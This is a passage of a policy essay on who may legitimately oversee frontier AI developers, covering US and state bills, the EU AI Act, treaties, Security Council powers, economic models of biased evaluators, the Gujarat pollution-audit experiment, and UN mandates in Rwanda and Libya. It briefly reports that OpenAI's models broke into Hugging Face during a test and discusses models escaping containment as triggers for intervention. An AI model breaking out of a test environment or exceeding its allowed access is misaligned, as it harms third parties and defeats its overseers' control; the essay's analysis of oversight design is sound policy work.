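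Each of these powers can end. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence from the AI industry. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

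The bill has gaps, however. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, including any lawful federal AI project. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers, so if dangerous models became much cheaper to build, the law might miss the companies building them. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so the verifier would be answerable to the Under Secretary but hardly at all to the people it is supposed to protect.

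A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let a different department, Homeland Security, order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have applied to that case. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. It would also clash with the FRONTIER Act, which lets federal officials restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Secretary's orders.

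Neither bill had become law by the start of December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The main change is to a provision that would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

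States differ in how much outside oversight they compel and how much they leave to developers' consent. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies the bill's requirement for independent third-party audits as its main difference from the frontier AI laws of California and New York. Developers covered by the requirement can't refuse an audit, although auditing a company's practices isn't the same as testing its models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 315 among the state laws that the original federal bill was meant to displace.

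Connecticut gives AI developers a legal incentive to accept outside inspection. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a pilot lasting several years. A developer certified by one of them would be in a better position if sued, though not immune. Developers decide for themselves whether that protection is worth undergoing an inspection.

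Accounts conflict on whether a similar California bill, SB 813, became law. According to the AI Frontiers essay, it failed this session. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that a Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025, but that it returned in January 2026 and passed its final votes on 30 August. The governor approved it on 9 September, and it is now Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes. A companion bill, AB 1405, became Chapter 178 on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

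The essay may have gone wrong because it describes a different version of SB 813, which would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. The law as passed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no such shield. A court may consider an audit but needn't treat it as decisive. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the rules for designating, suspending and dismissing verifiers. California certifies that verifiers are competent, but no developer has to hire one, so a verifier's authority over a company still comes from that company.

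On Raz's view, the case for compulsion is strongest where companies need a common rule, such as a minimum of testing before release. It is weaker for technical details that officials understand less well than the developers. Supporters of licensed verifiers can answer that specialists are able to stay closer to the technology than an agency can, but this helps only if the verifiers know enough, and a licence doesn't prove that they do. On Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a statute from an elected legislature has advantages over an invitation because the public can read it, courts can apply it and voters can remove the people who wrote it, although most of the world's population can't vote in American elections.

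### The EU's power over foreign developers

Home-state law doesn't fully account for the European Commission's power over American developers. The EU's member states gave it the power to legislate through treaties they signed, and its Parliament and Council used that power to pass the AI Act. The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. An American company can avoid the Act by leaving that market, but if it sells there and refuses the Commission's evaluation, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

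The EU has a good claim to set conditions for products used by Europeans, including whether they can be sold in Europe. Its claim is weaker when an order affects work done outside Europe for customers outside Europe. For example, forcing a company to stop training a model in Texas would let European officials decide for Americans too. The EU's AI Act also leaves out AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so governments have again exempted some of their own most dangerous uses.

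### Treaties

A treaty can solve a coordination problem between countries, which no national law can do. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each of them has reason to do without a bomb if its neighbours do the same, and inspections give it grounds to believe that they are. Raz thought this kind of service could justify authority.

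Treaties bind only the states that join them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Members can also leave with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Two or three states developing frontier AI could likewise ruin an agreement among all the others by refusing to join or by withdrawing.

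A treaty among democracies would largely meet Buchanan and Keohane's first condition, provided that their consent was real. A poor country that signs because it would otherwise lose access to AI has hardly been free to refuse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections but puts no such duty on the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI treaty that inspected newcomers and exempted the leaders would be open to the same complaint of unequal treatment. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, avoids this problem because it has no international inspectors and leaves each country to arrange its own oversight.

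### A Security Council decision

The UN Security Council can bind states that object. Once it finds a threat to the peace, it may impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the Charter, and Article 25 obliges every member to carry out its decisions. It could in principle order a country to admit inspectors to an AI laboratory, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto any such order against them.

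The veto also makes it hard to end a measure. If a decision has no end date, one permanent member can keep it in force by blocking its repeal, which David Caron called the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 and lifted most of them only in May 2003, long after several members had wanted to ease them. A halt to an AI project should therefore expire unless the Council votes to renew it.

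Every UN member has accepted the Charter, so the Security Council has some claim to the consent of democratic states. Its claim to accountability is weaker. In 2001 a Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and governments froze his assets. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the Union had violated his rights in carrying out the decision, because he had no chance to answer the evidence against him. The Council has since appointed an ombudsperson to review such listings. A developer named as a threat to the peace would need at least that much protection.

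Deferring to the Council about AI is also unlikely to help states act on their own reasons. The Council has no technical staff of its own to judge AI models, and its most powerful members are competing to build them. Its decision would deserve more deference if inspectors both sides trusted had established the facts.

### Necessity

Sometimes a danger arises before anyone is authorised to deal with it. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil before it reached the coast. Britain had no treaty right to do this, but no government protested.

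The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) allow a state to plead necessity only if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it affects. A state can't make the plea if it helped to cause the danger. The plea doesn't excuse aggression, and a state that makes it may still owe compensation.

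If a state pleads necessity to justify stopping a foreign AI project, the hardest condition to meet is that the danger is imminent. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the dangers were too uncertain and too far off to excuse Hungary, and that a state is not the sole judge of whether it can plead necessity. A government that stopped a foreign AI project because of a forecast would face the same objection, though it would have a stronger case if the system had already escaped and was attacking hospitals.

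Even a successful plea doesn't create authority. Raz gives the example of someone who protects the public by knocking out and locking up people who have a dangerous disease. This may be justified, but it doesn't give the captor a right to be obeyed. There is also little to assess under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, since there is no standing institution and nobody has consented. The intervener can still publish its evidence, accept a court's judgement and pay for needless damage.

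Two years after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked, governments agreed on a convention that lets coastal states act against wrecks that threaten them with oil pollution. They must normally consult the ship's home state first, keep their measures proportionate to the threat and compensate for damage caused by going further than necessary. Governments have had years of warnings about dangerous AI systems, so a government that has never tried to make similar rules would have a poor excuse for improvising in an emergency.

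### A say for those affected

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the agreements between OpenAI and its evaluators. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Under this principle, a contract between a developer and an evaluator isn't enough when other people face the danger, and a vote in one country's legislature may not be enough either.

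The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply. Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. If everyone who might be affected gets a vote, nearly everyone in the world gets a vote on nearly everything. For frontier AI this is less absurd than it sounds, because a dangerous system could reach any country with an internet connection. Halting a model can also harm people, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model would have helped find sooner.

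Some people who are affected by a decision deserve no vote on it. Robert Nozick observed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a woman's choice among four suitors changes all their lives, but the decision is still hers. Likewise, the fact that a rival company would profit from a halt is no reason to let it vote for one. It makes more sense to count people's interest in not being harmed than every gain or loss. Future generations share that interest but can't vote, and a dictatorship's delegate may not speak for its people.

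A worldwide vote on each test or recall would be too slow. The people affected can have a say in other ways, such as commenting on draft rules, complaining to a body that must respond, or electing those who choose the inspectors. The FRONTIER Act would require public notice and a chance to comment before its regulations took effect. California's new law also provides for consultation, but it favours the industry. The working groups that help write the standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency has to consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate".

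## Keeping an interested overseer impartial

An overseer with proper authority can still write a biased report, either too lenient or too alarming. Economists have worked out how much a reader can learn from such reports, and an experiment in India tested a way to make them more honest.

### How much a biased report can tell

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a somewhat different decision. Suppose an evaluator has measured the risk of an AI model on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). A regulator, who considers every value equally likely, has to choose the strictness of the safeguards on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to equal the risk. The evaluator wants it to exceed the risk by a fixed amount b, its bias, perhaps because its donors are very worried about AI. Each side's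 loss is the square of the gap between the strictness it wanted and the strictness it got. Both sides know b, and the evaluator can say anything without penalty.

The evaluator can't credibly report an exact number. If the risk is 0.40 and b is 0.05, the evaluator wants the regulator to choose 0.45, so it would report 0.45 if the regulator took its figures literally. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the evaluator would then have reason to report 0.50.

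An evaluator that prefers stricter safeguards can still be credible if its report is vague. Suppose it may rate the risk only as "low", "medium" or "high". When the risk is low, it would like slightly stricter safeguards than a "low" report will bring, but saying "medium" would make them much stricter than it wants, so it tells the truth. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the report reveals only which band the risk falls in.

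The width of the bands follows from a condition that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives. A regulator who knows only the band does best to choose its midpoint. At the boundary between two bands, the evaluator must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or it would misreport risks close to the boundary. If a(n) is the nth boundary, this gives

a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b.

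Each band is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N bands and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N bands are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

With b = 0.05, three bands give 0.6 and four give 1.2. The value must be below 1, so the report can have at most three levels. The lowest band is (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, wide. The next band is 0.2 wider than the lowest, so it ends at about 0.47. With b = 0.25, even two bands give exactly 1, so the regulator learns nothing from the report and always chooses 0.5.

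A lenient evaluator, which wants safeguards to be 0.05 too weak, produces the same bands in reverse:

| Report | True risk if the evaluator leans towards alarm | Regulator's choice | True risk if the evaluator leans towards leniency | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

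A report is most precise when it goes against the evaluator's interest. If an evaluator who favors a company says that its model is very dangerous, the regulator can act on that with some confidence. But when the same evaluator rates the danger as low, the actual level could be anywhere in a range that covers more than half the scale.

The regulator in this model knows the evaluator's bias and allows for it, so it is never fooled, but it still loses information. With b = 0.05, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.13, compared with 0.29 with no report and zero with an unbiased evaluator. Wolitzky shows that with these preferences both sides do better when reports are more informative, so even an evaluator that likes its bias has reason to welcome rules that make it more believable.

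The model is pessimistic in assuming that nobody can check the report and that lying goes unpunished. An evaluator of AI can publish its test logs, and a regulator can punish it for making things up. But the model is also optimistic, because even a small bias allows an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores every report and the evaluator has no reason to write a careful one.

### Overseers with opposite biases

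A regulator could ask for a second opinion. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second expert, who hears the first one's advice before speaking. Both experts know the truth and are biased. Consulting both is usually better if they lean in opposite directions, but if they lean the same way, the second adds nothing and the regulator should ask only the less biased one. Two opposed experts who would each reveal nothing alone can together reveal the exact truth over part of the scale.

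Roughly, this works because each expert has a reason to contest the other's exaggerations. If an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill does not contest an alarming claim, the claim is probably sound.

The benefit disappears if both experts are extreme, or if an extreme one speaks last. Even moderate experts never reveal everything they know when each speaks only once. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that they can reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

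Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole studied a different problem in *Advocates* (1999), how to get people to look for evidence. Suppose a regulator can base an investigator's reward only on the final decision. If one investigator has to look for evidence both for and against releasing a model, strong evidence on each side may cancel out and lead to the same decision as finding nothing. The investigator then has little reason to work hard on both. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, have a clear reason to search, but each may hide evidence that helps the other.

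For AI, this means that two evaluators chosen by the same developer are a poor substitute for one chosen by the developer and one chosen by its critics. A second evaluator chosen by the developer does little about bias, though it may still catch honest mistakes. Krishna and Morgan's model leaves out honest mistakes because it assumes that both experts know the truth. The critics' evaluator also needs the same access as the developer's, or it can't tell which claims to contest.

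### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a new audit system, run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. This arrangement is called auditee-pays because the party under review chooses and pays its reviewer.

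Gujarat already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

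The researchers randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, into 233 that got the new system and 240 that kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
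3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise re-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

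The new system cut this false reporting by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the drop wasn't a result of better auditors choosing to join. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, 39 per cent of reported particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of re-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most reason to, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far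 over the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though other things could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Without re-checks, a plant can bribe an assigned auditor. And if the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford to do the work.

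The old system resembles the case in which b is 0.25. Auditors filed much the same report for almost every plant. The regulator wasn't deceived; it thought the audits useless for enforcement and only skimmed them.

Pollution is easier to audit than AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same method should get similar results, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about what a model can do, because their results depend heavily on how hard they try to draw out its abilities. A developer may also change a model between the first test and the re-check. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes evaluating frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because they feared the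 regulator, so honest reports about AI would change less in a country whose government could not act on them.

### Credit ratings

Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

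This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the payment systems at random and the two agencies may differ in other ways. But a difference in method alone wouldn't readily explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake.

In 2008 rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to collect their fees upfront. An issuer could no longer wait to see a rating before paying for it, but it could still take its next bond to another agency. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against tying payment to results has the same limitation because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator may still believe that favourable findings will bring it more work or continued access.

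### Who funds AI evaluators, and which way they lean

Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from the companies they assess. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute is much larger, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, which would get more work if audits became compulsory, so its support for auditing calls for some caution. Its criticism of having companies pay for their own audits is more persuasive, because some evaluators earn their living that way.

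An evaluator funded by philanthropy doesn't need the developer's payments, but it depends on its donors instead. Many donors to AI safety give because they think AI could cause a catastrophe. An evaluator that kept finding little danger would weaken the case for its next grant, and a frightening result brings more attention than a reassuring one. Refusing companies' money, as METR does, therefore doesn't remove every interest in the result, though these incentives don't show that any evaluator exaggerates.

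Evaluators that depend on developers for future access also have a reason to soften their findings. This won't necessarily cancel out the pressure from donors to sound alarming, because the two pressures affect different statements. Donors may reward general warnings about where AI is heading, while a developer is more likely to resent a report of a specific failing in its latest model. An evaluator could therefore be too alarming about the industry as a whole while being too gentle with each company in it.

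Staff ties are harder to classify because they can bias an evaluator either way. A former employee of a developer may feel loyal to old colleagues, hold shares in the company or hope to return, while one who resigned in protest may want to prove that they were right. Readers who don't know which way an evaluator leans can't correct for it, even to the limited extent that the regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model can.

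### The remedies and their weaknesses

Pooled funding keeps companies from paying their own assessors directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading developer pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At the spending levels they used, each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

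Under a pooled fund, the industry would still be paying its evaluators. An evaluator would have less reason to please any one company, but it may have a reason to avoid findings that embarrass the whole industry, especially if contributions are voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to start the fund, which strengthens this worry. A compulsory levy collected by a regulator would be harder for companies to withdraw, but it would give the government more influence over the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list both options without choosing between them, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 away from companies paying their own auditors. In December the six companies that signed the White House accord were still free to choose their own auditors.

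If a third party assigns the evaluator, a developer can't shop for a lenient one. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audit systems in nine industries and classifies auditors by who selects them. Auditors chosen by the company they review have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again. When a public body appoints them, the same motive gives them a reason to do good work, but public tendering makes them slower to hire.

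Whoever assigns the evaluators also has interests. A government that relies on a developer's models might assign that developer the most lenient evaluator available. Random assignment prevents this only if there are enough qualified evaluators, and for a specialised subject such as biological weapons there may be only two or three. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, while private firms audit governance and ordinary security under public oversight. Public bodies would not have to compete for fees. But Stein and colleagues estimate that those in large jurisdictions could need hundreds of staff, and the government would still have its own interests.

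Disclosure takes little effort, and the evaluators' own standard already requires it. It lets readers discount a report, but in Sobel and Crawford's model the regulator knows the evaluator's bias, b, exactly and still learns nothing when b is 0.25. Disclosure can even make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. Those advisers inflated their suggestions more when they had to disclose this interest, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure is most useful when someone can act on it, for example by choosing another evaluator.

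Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator, in either direction. They make it harder to reward a lenient evaluator with a job. They also keep out some of the few people who understand the systems, and a long wait may put engineers off becoming evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of developers work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors, without leading the audit. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

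Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the case. It works well for personal ties, since an evaluator whose sister works at OpenAI can test Google's models instead. It doesn't help when the whole organisation shares the conflict. If a testing organisation depends on OpenAI for access, all its staff have that conflict, and there may be no other organisation able to take over. Recusal also relies on people to disclose their ties, unless somebody keeps a register and checks it.

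Limits on shareholdings remove the most obvious financial stake. Many AI experts own shares in frontier developers, so banning all shareholders from audits could leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold shares directly in the company under review, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. But former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly, and many people hold shares in listed AI companies indirectly through index funds.

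Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client are harder to apply in frontier AI than in other fields, where a common ceiling is 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get nearly 17 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the ceiling may need to be higher for frontier AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. Other clients would make an auditor less dependent on each developer, but consulting for companies that build on a developer's models could create new conflicts of interest.

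A separate body can inspect evaluators' work and bar those who do it badly. The American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from it in consulting fees. In response, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

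Such a body can catch alarmism as well as leniency if it repeats tests instead of only reviewing paperwork. But it needs independent funding and its own experts, whom it would have to recruit from the same small pool. Formal powers aren't enough either, since Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors before the experiment began. Under the American board, companies still paid their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this.

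The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory insurance as an alternative to licensed verifiers, which developers would typically select and pay under the existing bills. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to hire strict assessors, and competition for customers gives it a reason not to exaggerate the danger. The idea has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system, which still tests cars and medical devices.

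Boiler explosions were common enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to cover. Frontier AI could cause losses far larger than any policy limit or the insurer's entire capital. Because the insurer pays nothing more beyond that point, it has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents, though it has good reason to prevent moderate ones. Koivula and Tlaie point out that insurance also depends on liability law. If a court can't make the developer pay for the damage, the insurer doesn't have to pay either.

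### What a Gujarat-style system for AI would need

Several of these remedies would work better together. A levy could pay for evaluations, a body outside the industry could assign the evaluators, and a second team could repeat a random share of the tests on a preserved copy of the same model. To make the results comparable, evaluators could register their methods and criteria in advance, which Brundage and colleagues recommend to guard against bias. An accuracy bonus would have to penalise false alarms as well as missed dangers, and it would suit only tests that a second team can reliably repeat. For forecasts and other questions of judgement, a regulator would do better to hear from evaluators with opposite leanings and let them reply to each other.

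The system would also have to deal with access to models, which had no close equivalent in Gujarat. The plants couldn't refuse their assigned auditor, but a developer that no longer pays its evaluators can still reward them with early access to its next model or punish them by withholding it. Ending the developer's control over payment would achieve little if it still controlled access.

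## Writing and limiting the mandate

Better ways of paying and assigning overseers reduce their bias but don't remove it, so an overseer's powers also need written limits. The 2001 criteria for humanitarian intervention help decide whether anyone should intervene, while a mandate governs what the intervener may do once a body with the authority to approve the intervention has done so. Two UN mandates, for Rwanda in 1994 and Libya in 2011, show which limits constrain an intervener that has interests of its own.

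### The clauses

A full mandate has nine clauses, each of which guards against a different abuse.

| Clause | Abuse it prevents | What it might say for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Using the power for some other goal | Keep a model from escaping its developer's control |
| Covered parties | Singling out a rival or sparing a friend | Every developer whose training runs exceed a stated size |
| Trigger | Acting on a pretext | A model breaks out of a sealed environment in an agreed test |
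| Permitted measures | Doing more than the danger requires | Pause training, but don't seize or copy the model |
| Command | Giving interested people control, or leaving nobody to answer for mistakes | One named official gives all orders |
| Duration | Staying on after the danger has passed | The pause lasts 30 days |
| Renewal | Extending the power out of habit | A court may extend the pause if it sees new evidence |
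| Review | Leaving the overseer to judge its own conduct | An outside inspector checks the overseer's work every week |
| Exit | Demanding more each time the developer complies | Training resumes once the model passes the test it failed |

A gap in one clause of the mandate can undo the limits set by others. The overseer could get around an end date if it can renew its own powers, or around a narrow purpose if it alone decides what serves that purpose.

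### Rwanda, 1994

In April 1994 extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias began to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority. They killed about 800,000 people in roughly a hundred days. The UN had a small peacekeeping mission there, UNAMIR. The Security Council cut it, then voted in May to enlarge it to 5,500 troops, but hardly any country sent them. In June France offered to lead a force of its own until the peacekeepers were ready.

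France had an obvious conflict of interest. It had long supported the government whose forces were now doing the killing, against the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army. A later report for the Rwandan government, quoted by Daily Sabah, says that France armed and trained the regime to expand its own power in Africa. The RPF opposed the French force, and five of the Council's fifteen members abstained when it approved resolution 929 on 22 June. The resolution set these terms:

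- Purpose: a strictly humanitarian operation to help protect refugees, displaced people and civilians at risk.
- Impartiality: the force had to be impartial and neutral, and could not place itself between the two armies.
- Measures: "all necessary means" to achieve the humanitarian aims.
- Command: the participating states kept command of their troops and paid for them.
- Duration: two months, or less if the Secretary-General found that the enlarged UNAMIR was ready sooner.
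- Reporting: the participating states and the Secretary-General had to report regularly to the Council, for the first time within 15 days.

Suspicion of France helped shape these limits. In the UN Security Council's *3392nd Meeting* (1994), the American representative, Madeleine Albright, said the members had narrowed the resolution's scope to answer doubts about the force's role. A confidential cable, New Zealand MFAT's *Security Council* (1994), reported the day before the vote that France had amended its draft to win enough support. But France objected to New Zealand's request for a report from UNAMIR's commander, Roméo Dallaire. Few people were better placed to contradict the French account, which is a good reason for a mandate to require reports from someone other than the intervener.

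France sent about 2,500 soldiers (Boisbouvier, 2024, *Génocide des Tutsis au Rwanda*) and set up a protected zone in the south-west. A French commission of historians later found that the operation saved many lives but came too late for most of Rwanda's Tutsis, who had died in the first weeks (JURIST, 2021, *French commission on Rwanda genocide finds France bears responsibility*). The force also failed people it could have reached. On 27 June a French patrol met Tutsi survivors in the hills of Bisesero and left them there. By the time French troops returned three days later, the killers had murdered hundreds more.

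BBC News' *France was 'blind' to Rwanda genocide, French report says* reports accusations that some of the killers hid in the French zone. Many escaped abroad. The resolution didn't mention arresting suspects, and French officials said they had no mandate to arrest them. The neutrality rule was written to stop France from helping its old allies against the RPF, but it also gave France a reason not to detain those allies. The independent inquiry that reported to the United Nations (1999) concluded that there can be no neutrality "in the face of genocide". A force can treat killers and victims differently and still be impartial, as long as it would arrest anyone who organised a massacre, whichever side they were on. Likewise, an impartial overseer of AI may stop one company and leave its competitor alone if only the first has a model that escapes.

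The time limit worked better. France withdrew within the two months, despite fears that it would stay to prop up its allies. But before the force deployed, the Czech representative had pointed out that UNAMIR would need nearly three months to get ready. The United Nations inquiry found that when the French left, the peacekeepers had only the bare minimum of troops to take over their zone. A short mandate for an intervener with its own interests therefore needs a plan for who takes over. If a regulator lets a rival company's engineers contain a runaway model because nobody else can, the regulator should have its own team ready before their authority expires.

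Command was a problem from the start. Nigeria and New Zealand warned that two forces with separate commanders would get in each other's way. The RPF reacted so badly to the involvement of Congo, Senegal and Togo in the French operation that Dallaire evacuated 42 of their soldiers serving in UNAMIR. UNAMIR also ended up carrying messages between the French and the RPF. Two government departments with power over the same AI model could cause similar confusion, as the American bills on emergency shutdowns might if both became law.

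Rwanda's government held a seat on the Council and voted for the operation. Its support did not prove that the mandate was fair, since it was losing the war and had reason to hope the French would help. The same caution applies when a developer welcomes a particular overseer.

### Libya, 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose against their ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. By mid-March his troops were close to Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had threatened to show no mercy. On 17 March the Security Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but barred them from sending an occupation force of any form. The Council set no end date for the use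 of force and said only that it was ready to review the measures at any time.

France, Britain and the United States began bombing two days later, and NATO soon took over. The air strikes stopped Gaddafi's advance on Benghazi but continued for seven months, while rebels took the capital and then caught and killed him. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, joined Brazil, Russia, India and China in complaining that a mandate to protect civilians had become a war to change the government.

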